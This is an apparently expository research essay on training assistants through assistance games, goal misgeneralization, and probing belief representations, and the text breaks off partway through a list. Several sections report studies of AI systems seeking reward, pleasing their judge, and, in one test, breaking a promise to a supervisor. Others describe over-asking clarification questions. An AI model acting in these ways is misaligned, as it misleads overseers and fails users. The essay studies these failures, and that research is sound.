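A person in the game can break a misplaced block but can't refuse permission for an action or switch the assistant off. The closest the assistant comes to deference is waiting for more information, which it has a direct incentive to do because a wrong block lowers the score by a point. The assistant's success in the game doesn't show whether it would accept being stopped halfway through building a house.

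### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants in a similar way:

- The user's and assistant's messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state.
- The goal is a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection.
- A language model that has read the description plays the user. The assistant doesn't see the description.
- At the end, another language model reads the description and judges whether the conversation completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could do this instead.

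The training method is meant to avoid the two weaknesses the paper attributes to RLHF, because the reward depends on the whole conversation and comes from a judge who knows the task.

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a version of this recipe. Their program simulates the next few turns of the conversation after each reply and rewards replies that lead to good results. They trained the model on programming tasks, then tested it on a separate set of questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. But it also asked for unnecessary clarification on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

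They also had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time.

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to programming. The assistant gets a rough description of a function, while the simulated user has the finished code and answers questions about it for up to ten rounds. The assistant succeeds only if its code passes ten hidden tests. A model that had to write the code without asking questions succeeded 6.9% of the time. Letting it ask questions raised this to 22.4%, and training raised it further to 40.4%. During training, a second model with access to the finished code scored each of the assistant's messages. When the second model didn't have that access, the assistant reached only 31.2%.

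M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent trial of the recipe in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and had a language model turn what remained into a short request. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

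When the assistant could ask one question per missing detail, training raised this share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When it could not ask questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions but not its guesses.

The skill carried over to real users. M R and colleagues asked 76 people to describe a picture so that the assistant could reproduce it, and let them stop answering whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's images improved more. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but each picture took about 440 seconds instead of 534.

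The assistant was worse at deciding when to stop asking. In simulated conversations where it could decide, it tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details. This is unsurprising, because in training it always had to keep asking until it reached its question limit or the user lost patience. It could learn which questions to ask, but it had no practice in choosing between asking and acting. An assistance game needs both skills, and the off-switch result is about the second.

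### Where a score replaces the user's reward

In Minecraft, the program calculates the reward directly from the plan. Nobody can do this for most conversations, so the language-model experiments use a substitute.

| Experiment | What the assistant can't see | What it earns reward for |
|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues | House plan | Correct blocks, calculated from the plan |
| Zhou and colleagues | Finished code | Passing hidden tests, through a model that scores each message |
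| M R and colleagues | Missing details | Details that a language model finds in the final description |
| Wu and colleagues | A target article or problem | A match with the reference and a language model's engagement score, minus a penalty for length |

Each experiment makes the substitution at a different point. Zhou and colleagues test what the code does, but only in ten cases. M R and colleagues count every recovered detail equally in training, although a user may care much more about some than others. They acknowledge that higher scores don't necessarily mean more satisfied users.

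In Wu and colleagues' experiment, part of the reward doesn't depend on the goal. On document editing, one version of their assistant raised the similarity to the target article from 32.2 to 36.8 out of 100, while a language model's rating of its interactivity doubled from 46 to 92. Some of that interactivity presumably helps users, but an assistant could also raise its rating by being lively and asking unnecessary questions.

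*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties the reward less closely to the outcome. It trains an assistant to ask questions before starting a long research task. A question scores higher if its wording is close to an item on a hidden list of what the user wants, and loses points if it is repetitive or irrelevant. The assistant gets this reward whether or not the answer improves the final report. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which introduces a test of clarifying questions, warns that a question can sound reasonable and still not help, so it scores the whole conversation.

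Using a judge who knows the goal removes the assistant's incentive to fool the user, but the assistant can still gain by fooling the judge. When Zhou and colleagues used a language model to choose between possible messages, the messages' length and format easily swayed its choices, even though it had access to the finished code. Laidlaw and colleagues' argument assumes a judge as capable as the assistant. If the assistant can produce work whose faults the judge misses, training will reward that work just as it rewards work that achieves the user's goal.

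## Testing whether the trained assistant pursues the user's goal or a stand-in

An agent that learned a stand-in goal may pursue it just as skilfully in situations where that goal and the intended one call for different actions. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it differs from ordinary failure in a new situation, where the agent acts less competently.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because it had learned to run right.

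*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, despite receiving penalties. An assistant that has learned to follow its user rather than serve the user's goal would likewise copy the user's mistakes.

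### Stand-in goals for an assistant

In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, an assistant could pursue several stand-in goals and earn nearly the same reward as it would by pursuing what the user wants. If most training houses have roofs, finishing a typical house usually finishes the right one. People lay blocks in rows, so repeating the user's last move is often correct. Wrong blocks lead to corrections, so an assistant that the user rarely corrects usually has a high score. A chat assistant scored by a language model could also learn to give answers the model rates highly, which earns the same reward as serving the user wherever those ratings are right.

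For each of these there is a situation that separates it from the intended goal.

| Stand-in goal | Test situation | If the assistant serves the user | If it pursues the stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a typical house | The user wants a walled garden and has planted flower beds inside the walls | It leaves the garden open | It adds a roof |
| Repeat the user's last move | The user breaks one block to make a window, after making three identical windows | It leaves the wall around the gap alone | It breaks the neighbouring blocks |
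| End corrections | The assistant is 80% sure of a block within the user's reach and 50% sure of one the user can't reach | It places the first, worth 0.6 points on average | It places the second, which nobody can correct |
| Please the judge | A program has a bug that the judge always misses, and the fix makes the code look clumsy | It fixes the bug | It leaves the bug |

Laidlaw and colleagues' published results don't show which goal their assistant is pursuing. For instance, it helped a participant lower a wall that was too high. An assistant that repeats the user's last move would have done the same, so the window is a better test.

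### Telling a wrong prior from a wrong goal

An assistant that puts a roof on the garden may be trying to serve the user but wrongly expect them to want a roof, because nearly all the houses it trained on had one. Or it may be pursuing a stand-in goal. Developers need to know which, because the remedies differ. Observing more of the user's behaviour will correct a wrong prior about what the user wants, provided that the true goal is among those the assistant considers. A stand-in goal would persist, because learning more about what the user wants gives the assistant no reason to do it.

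Suppose, in an invented example, that 95% of training houses had roofs but half of users want none, and that users who don't want a roof are three times as likely to plant each flower bed inside the walls. Each roof block earns a point if the user wants a roof and loses a point otherwise. After *n* beds, a Bayesian assistant whose prior comes from the training houses gives odds of 19/3ⁿ that the user wants a roof. It should stop adding roof blocks once those odds fall below one.

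| Flower beds | Belief in a roof, from a 95% prior | Expected points for a roof block | Assistant with the wrong prior | Assistant that finishes typical houses | Assistant that never met a roofless house in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | +0.90 | Adds roof | Adds roof | Adds roof |
| 2 | 68% | +0.36 | Adds roof | Adds roof | Adds roof |
| 3 | 41% | −0.17 | Stops | Adds roof | Adds roof |
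| 5 | 7% | −0.85 | Stops | Adds roof | Adds roof |

With the right prior for these users, one bed would have been enough. The assistant with the wrong prior therefore makes real mistakes after one or two beds, but stops making them at three, as predicted. A developer who tested only with two beds could not tell any of the assistants apart.

The last two columns are identical, so the test needs a goal that occurred in training, even if rarely. Developers who sampled the house plans can check whether it did. They also have to make sure that the assistant has taken the flower beds into account, since an assistant with a poor model of the human could treat them as irrelevant. If the assistant starts laying a path between the beds and still builds a roof over them, it has registered the garden but isn't using that information to decide about the roof.

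The evidence must also leave unchanged whatever the suspected stand-in depends on. If the user expressed the same wish by breaking roof blocks, an assistant that aimed to end corrections would also stop building the roof, and would pass the test. To test for an assistant that repeats the last move, a developer can show it two histories that end in the same broken block, one suggesting that the user wants a window and the other that the wall is too high. An assistant that pursues the user's goal should make a different next move in each case.

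A partial stand-in goal is harder to detect. Suppose the assistant's objective is the user's points plus half a point for every roof block. It then continues until its belief in a roof drops below 25%, which takes four beds instead of three. A Bayesian assistant with no such bonus but a 98% prior on a roof would also stop at four. Raising the penalty for a wrong block can distinguish the two, because it reduces the bonus's relative weight but not the prior's effect on the belief.

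### Searching for the situations that matter

Once developers know a situation that exposes a stand-in goal, they can add it to training. Langosco and colleagues prevented the failure in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. But developers have to know which situations to add, and how many. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find such situations automatically.

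The running example is a mouse in a maze that earns a reward for reaching some cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" is a good stand-in for "go to the cheese". A level is called "distinguishing" if pursuing the stand-in there can reduce the agent's reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over training levels. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels distinguish the user's goal from the stand-in of going to the corner. An agent that always goes to the corner can lose at most 0.01 on average, so training that ends within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that agent. If 90% of the levels in deployment are distinguishing and the agent can lose more than 0.5 on each, it can lose more than 0.45 on average. The paper's first theorem proves that such an agent exists whenever the share of distinguishing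 levels in training is no larger than the allowed gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible average. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training finds this agent.

The alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. Regret on a level is the best achievable reward minus the agent's own,

G(π; level) = max over π′ of V(π′; level) − V(π; level),

where V is the expected reward. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has no regret while the cheese is in the corner, so the adversary moves the cheese.

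The second theorem states that any agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mix of levels. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum therefore has at most ε of regret on any level, or on any mix of levels.

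Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, which was the stand-in. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and training levels had so few keys that it made sense to collect them all. They varied the share of levels that distinguished the goal from the stand-in from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

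Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze with 1%. The best of them, which could edit levels and knew the highest achievable reward on each, generalized correctly in all three mazes whenever the share was above zero.

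The results were less reliable when the adversary had to estimate the highest achievable reward from the best score any attempt had reached. In the key maze, agents seldom did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so the adversary underestimated the achievable reward on those levels, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. If training contains no distinguishing levels, the adversary can find them only if its edits can create them.

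A stand-in goal may also be a temporary stage of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) followed an agent in a similar maze. The cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the corner region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later to go straight to the cheese. If developers stop training at the middle stage, the agent has the wrong goal, even though more training on the same data would have corrected it.

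Minimax regret is harder to apply to assistants than to the mazes, because an assistant can't see the user's goal the way the mouse can see the cheese. Some regret is therefore unavoidable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem that allows for this, but an adversary that may choose the user's goal can still make the assistant far too cautious. Suppose that doing what the user wants is worth 10, doing the opposite is worth −10, and asking first reduces the value by 2. Acting on a guess leads to a regret of 20 if the user wants the opposite, while asking leads to a regret of 2 with every user. Minimizing the worst case therefore means always asking, even if only one user in a thousand wants the opposite and acting at once is worth 9.98 on average, compared with 8 for asking.

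Developers could let the adversary choose only the circumstances, such as which blocks the user can reach, and keep the mix of goals fixed. This would test for stand-in goals without distorting the prior. The reward must still be trustworthy in the rare situations the adversary finds, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption holds in the house-building game, where the program calculates the reward from the plan, but probably not for a chat assistant scored by a language model.

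### Goals left over from earlier training

A chat assistant would probably be trained on an assistance game after stages such as RLHF, so goals learned in those stages might persist.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how learned goals generalise in agents that see a picture of a maze and learn to reach an object of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents had the same goal object throughout training, and others switched to a second one in a later stage. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each of 108 agents went to first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including shapes and a colour that no agent had seen in training, with 100 mazes for each pair.

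The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, with a larger difference between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects.

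Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it would have otherwise.

A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a target. Suppose, for illustration, that the target is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. The agent then trains on a red diamond, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. The missing 1 is split equally, so red rises to 1.5 and diamond to 0.5, while cross stays at 1. Given a black cross and a black diamond, the agent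 prefers the cross, even though it was last trained on diamonds.

The full model also estimates how quickly agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one with another. With 57 parameters shared across 298 agents, it predicted their preferences well. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. A variant that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the differences in preferences. All the agents had the same architecture and learned by the same algorithm in simple mazes, so the numbers won't carry over to language models.

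If RLHF has already taught a chat assistant to value the user's approval, and approval tends to go with success in the assistance game, further training could mostly strengthen that goal instead of teaching the assistant to pursue the user's goal. Developers could check this by running the same tests on the model before and after the assistance stage, using cases where a user would approve of an answer that doesn't serve them.

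### Testing for an assistant that pleases its judge

The goal of pleasing the judge is harder to remove than the other stand-in goals. A model that correctly predicts what its judge wants earns full reward in every training situation, so adding more situations doesn't penalize this goal. An adversary that searches for high-regret situations won't expose it either if regret is calculated from the judge's scores.

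In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model's beliefs about its grader (the process that scores it) change. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Simply telling a model in the prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because the model may disbelieve it or recognize a test. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader's preference was an established fact. A model that then follows the grader might still be trying to serve users, having inferred that users want the same thing. So the documents also gave users, or the developer's leadership, the opposite preference. A second copy of the model received documents with the two preferences swapped.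 For a feature *f* of the model's output,

grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers first used harmless features of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks. To validate the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps correctly indicated whom each model had learned to please.

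They then tested several stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which had no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other parties changed little. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

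This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but it comes from one run, and the trend varied between tests. The effect also may not be general. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it.

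The method would suit a chat assistant trained on an assistance game. Developers could give one copy documents in which the conversation judge prefers long answers and users prefer short ones, and give another copy documents in which these preferences are reversed. An assistant that serves users should give short answers in the first case and long answers in the second. If it follows the judge's preferences instead, it has not adopted the game's hidden goal as its own, however well it infers what users want.

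### Why such goals spread in training

A stand-in goal can become more common even if the reward never refers to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy program whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions spread during training, and one that tended to accompany bad actions declined. The paper tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe selection. In its simplest form,

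change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

Suppose half of an assistant's answers flatter the judge and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the other half earn 0.5. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025, and the average reward is 0.55. If each answer becomes more common in proportion to its reward, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.025 / 0.55 in one round, from 50% to about 54.5%. The rise is the same whether or not flattery caused the higher reward, but a trait that none of the answers displays can't spread.

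Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may be variety in training, which *Physics of RL* hypothesizes makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. This is plausibly because training reinforces thinking about the grader in every environment, but reinforces a habit suited to one environment only there.

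Training on more kinds of users and tasks, as is usually advised, does help against stand-ins such as finishing typical houses. But variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the judge over serving the user, because both strategies work across all users and tasks. Pleasing the judge gains an advantage when the judge is wrong, since only the assistant that pleases the judge is rewarded in those cases. A more accurate judge may therefore help developers of an assistance game more than a larger collection of tasks.

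### Whether uncertainty would protect the user

A defender of assistance games could reply that a suitably uncertain assistant would notice an unfamiliar situation and ask for help before pursuing a stand-in goal did any harm. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) tried this in CoinRun by letting an agent hand control to an expert when its situation seemed unfamiliar, and compared several rules for deciding when to do so.

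Asking for help consistently improved the results. But the rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to call the expert only after the agent had gone wrong. Further tests suggested that the network didn't represent the coin at all. It hadn't needed to during training, because running right was enough to succeed, so a coin in an unusual place didn't make it more uncertain.

Training on an assistance game gives an agent more incentive to represent the user's goal, because it can't earn much reward without paying attention to the user. But the agent may still be uncertain about the wrong thing. If a user is building a walled garden, an assistant that aims to complete typical houses might be unsure which roof is typical for those walls, and ask whether the user wants a flat roof or a sloping one. Developers who measure deference by counting questions would record this as deference.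 They can test whether it is by having the user answer "neither" and checking whether the assistant leaves the garden without a roof.

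## Looking inside the network for a belief about the user's goal

An assistant that makes a bad recommendation may have misjudged what the user wants, or it may have judged correctly and then chosen badly. Developers often can't distinguish these cases with behavioural tests, nor can they use such tests to rule out habits that nobody thought to test for. To learn more, they have to examine what happens inside the network.

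### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a quantity from those numbers. To estimate the probability that a user wants cheap flights, for example, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on conversations where they know the right answer, without changing the model, and then test the probe on new conversations.

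If the probe works, the information is present in the hidden state. But training may not have put it there, since Mikulik and colleagues could decode much of an ideal agent's state from the memory of an untrained recurrent network. It is also possible that the probe, rather than the network, is doing the inference, using a hidden state that only records the user's choices. Researchers can test for the first problem by probing the model before training, and for the second by checking whether an equally simple probe does as well when given only the raw choices.

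The information may also have no effect on the model's choices. To find out, researchers overwrite part of the hidden state with values from conversations in which the belief was different, and check whether the model's choice changes to the one that the new belief implies. This requires a task in which they can calculate that choice.

### A booking assistant with a known ideal

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used a task of this kind. A language model plays a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user then reveals which flight they wanted, but never says why.

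The user's preference θ consists of four numbers, one for each feature, and each number is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A −1 for price means a strong preference for cheap flights. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. If φ₁ to φ₄ are a flight's features, scaled from 0 to 1, its value to the user is

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄,

and the user picks the flight with the highest value.

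With so few possible users, a short program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This "Bayesian assistant" starts with all users equally likely, rules out those who would have chosen differently after each choice, and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Suppose the first three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest. That leaves price preferences of −1, −0.5 and 0, which the program treats as about equally likely, so their mean is about −0.5. It has learned nothing about the other features, so in the next round it recommends the cheapest flight again. This may be wrong if the user cares more about duration, but it is the best guess after one choice. On new sets of flights, the program picks the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

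None of the eight language models that Qiu and colleagues tested came close to this without further training. The best reached 58% after five rounds, and the three smallest reached 37% or 38%. Random guessing gives 33%, and people who played the assistant reached 47%. Most models hardly improved after the first round. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) says that models without further training often make simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

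These were older models, and newer ones that reason at length before answering are better at this. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* (2026) found that extended reasoning makes models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence, but only modestly better at choosing what evidence to gather. An assistant needs both skills to decide whether to ask a question.

Qiu and colleagues then trained two versions of each of the three smallest models on 6,240 simulated conversations. One version learned to copy an "oracle" that always recommends the flight the user wants, and the other learned to copy the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, after five rounds. Its training covered only flights, so the other two rows measure transfer.

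| Task | Before training | Trained on users' true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% (Bayesian assistant) |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (Bayesian assistant) |
| Shopping for real products | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (Gemma trained on shopping) |

The other two models show the same order in every row. The shopping result is the most useful for assistance games because nobody could write an exact Bayesian assistant for that task.

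Being wrong was not enough to make the wrong guesses helpful. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the true choices with random mistakes, accuracy on flights was only 45%. The teacher's prior mattered less, since a Bayesian assistant whose prior was roughly the opposite of Gemma's assumptions still taught it to reach 66%.

The researchers also tested the models on the choices of 500 people. Accuracy was lower in every case because people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. Models trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers still did better than those trained on true choices, and even better than the Bayesian assistant itself. This is probably because the Bayesian assistant's model of the user doesn't allow for mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the user's real preference.

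### Four requirements for a Bayesian assistant

van Steenkiste and Linzen conclude that language models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. Accuracy alone can't establish this, so Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined the inside of Qiu and colleagues' models. They set four requirements, each harder to meet than the last: the model acts like the Bayesian assistant, represents its belief, acts on that belief, and computes its choice from the belief in the right way. Their main results are for Gemma.

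The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, while the model trained on true choices agreed with it 69% of the time. Reordering the earlier rounds did not affect either model, which is correct because Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. The first model's uncertainty had a correlation of 0.61 with the ideal, compared with 0.30 for the second model's. When the first model disagreed with the Bayesian assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its last.

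Linear probes estimated the probability of each of the five possible preferences for each feature. Tsvilodub and colleagues measured how far these estimates diverged from the exact belief after four rounds, where zero is a perfect match. The best probes scored 0.25 on the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers and 0.40 on the one trained on true choices. Assigning equal probability to every preference would score between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and probes on the original Gemma did hardly better. The belief therefore came from training, but a more accurate belief in a particular conversation did not predict a more accurate choice, so it is unclear whether the model was using it.

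**Acting on the belief.** For each feature, the researchers averaged the hidden states from the 500 training conversations with the strongest evidence that the user wanted, say, short flights. They called the average *v* and mixed it into the hidden state *h* of other conversations:

*h*′ = 0.5*h* + 0.5*v*.

They then gave the Bayesian assistant the same new belief to find out what the model should recommend. The recommendation should change in about a third of conversations and stay the same in the rest. The score is the average of the model's success rates on these two groups, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 50%. The model trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers scored 77%. A random edit of the same size had almost no effect. The model trained on true choices scored about 53%, but the researchers had tuned the edit for the other model, which may have lowered this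 score.

An edit to a single piece of text in a single layer had no effect, and edits generally worked better when they covered more text and more layers. The scores above come from an edit to 33 consecutive pieces of text in eight layers. In the upper layers, the probes could still decode the belief, but changing it there had no effect, so a developer who relied on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that those layers played a role.

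The model doesn't seem to keep a running belief that it updates each round either. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of the connections between parts of the conversation. When each recommendation could draw only on the latest feedback and whatever the model had carried forward, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When the final recommendation could draw on all the earlier rounds at once, but the rounds could not build on each other, agreement fell only to 68%. The model apparently recomputes much of its belief from the whole history, so there may be no single place where a developer can read it.

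The researchers used the Bayesian assistant's formula to choose a flight based on each model's decoded belief. For the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers, this raised agreement by only two percentage points, to 86%, so the model was already using its belief about as well as possible. For the model trained on true choices, agreement rose by nine points, to 78%, so that model had been failing to use some of its information about the user.

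They also swapped beliefs between the two models. Editing the weaker model with the better model's hidden states raised its score from about 53% to 61%, still far below the better model's 77%. The opposite swap lowered the better model's score to 61%. The two models therefore seem to differ both in the quality of their beliefs and in how they use them.

| | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's answers | Trained on users' true choices |
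|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Error of the decoded belief | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Score after editing the belief (50% if the model never changes its choice) | 77% | about 53% |
| Agreement gained if a formula chooses from the decoded belief | 2 points | 9 points |

Tsvilodub and colleagues judge that the better model only partly meets the last two requirements. Both the swaps and the formula examine only its choices, so they don't show whether or how the network calculates expected value. The editing result is also the least general. The effect was present in Llama but close to chance in Qwen, even though the same training had raised Qwen's accuracy on flights from 37% to 68%. An assistant can therefore become much better at serving users without any sign that a belief about them determines its choices.

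### Why correct answers taught less

Developers usually train networks on correct answers, but here that instilled the belief less well than training on the answers of an uncertain reasoner who was often wrong. This result need not contradict the argument that log loss leads to Bayes' rule. At the optimum, a network trained on true choices would output the exact probability of each choice given the history, but a single true choice is a noisy guide to that probability.

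Suppose the evidence so far gives flight 1 a 60% chance of being the user's choice and the other two flights 20% each. In ten such conversations, the oracle recommends flight 1 about six times and another flight about four times, for reasons that don't appear in the conversation. The Bayesian assistant gives the same answer all ten times, normally flight 1, so a network that copies the Bayesian assistant gets a consistent example of what to conclude from the evidence.

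If noise alone explained the gap, more training data should close it. Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding conversations, so something besides noise may contribute to it.

The drawback is that developers need an ideal reasoner to copy, and exact ones exist only for small problems. They could train on small problems and rely on transfer, as in the shopping task, or use an approximate reasoner. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero already does something similar in Minecraft. Its network learns moves by copying a search that averages over the network's uncertain predictions of the house. Interventions could help show whether the network's moves depend on those predictions when the search is off.

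### Beliefs that don't reach the action

Models not specially trained for a task can leave much more of their information unused. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The model knows the payoffs but has to infer how often the opponent plays each action. It then only needs to compare the expected payoffs of its two actions.

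Sobotka and colleagues decoded each model's belief with a linear probe and calculated the best action under it. In about 95% of games, this action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. The probes were not simply doing the inference, because for some hidden facts, such as which of two types the opponent was, a linear formula applied to the raw game record did no better than chance, while the probe did much better.

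Part of the problem was that Llama strongly favoured whichever action was labelled A, regardless of the opponent and even when the researchers listed that action second. Shifting the hidden states towards a different belief about the opponent moved the models' play in the right direction in around 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance. An effect this small could mean that the models barely use the belief, or that the probe captured only part of what they use. The payoff comparison avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't alter the hidden states. It shows that the information was available and that the models played worse than it allowed.

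The beliefs also got worse as the game went on. Early on, the models revised them roughly according to Bayes' rule. By round ten, the correlation between their revisions and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models reacted too weakly to new evidence. An assistant with this weakness could understand a user well at first but be slow to notice when the user changed their mind.

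Newer models do better, at least on measures that don't require access to their hidden states. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its own stated belief would have raised the payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. Models that reasoned before answering mostly lost the preference for particular letters.

None of these models had trained on the games, whereas Qiu and colleagues' models had trained on flights. The two-point gap in the better flight model suggests that suitable training can make a model's choices follow from its beliefs. But that model had 9 billion parameters and had to distinguish only 624 possible users. Nobody can calculate the ideal belief about a real user's goal, so researchers would have to fit probes to goals that they assigned or that users reported. The probes could measure how much information the hidden state contains about the goal,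 but not how uncertain the model should be.

### From choosing a flight to deferring

The flight task also leaves out the decision that matters most for the off-switch result, which is whether to defer. The model must always recommend a flight, and its instructions are to use its best judgement and not to say that it needs more information. All of Tsvilodub and colleagues' edits also pushed the model towards a definite belief, for example that the user strongly prefers short flights. Whether a machine defers depends on what it does when its belief becomes less definite.

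Developers could test whether an assistant acts on its uncertainty by giving it the option to ask the user, then editing its belief to be less certain. Suppose booking a flight is worth 10 if the user wants it and −10 if they don't, not booking is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 2. If the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that the user wants the flight, booking at once is worth 9 and asking is worth 7.5. At 60%, booking is worth 2 and asking is worth 4. Editing the belief from 95% to 60% should therefore make the assistant ask. If it books the flight anyway, its uncertainty doesn't protect the user, even if a probe can decode it accurately.

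## Using a language model as prior and likelihood in explicit inference

If an ordinary program stores the belief about the user, developers don't have to search a network for it. The program needs a list of goals the user might have, a prior over them, and the probability of the user's words under each goal. Nobody can write down these probabilities for every goal people express in conversation, but a language model can estimate them because it has learned to predict human writing.

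The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model reads the conversation and proposes goals in plain words, such as "wants cocoa".
2. The program prompts the model to play a person with each goal in turn, and records the probability the model gives to what the user actually said.
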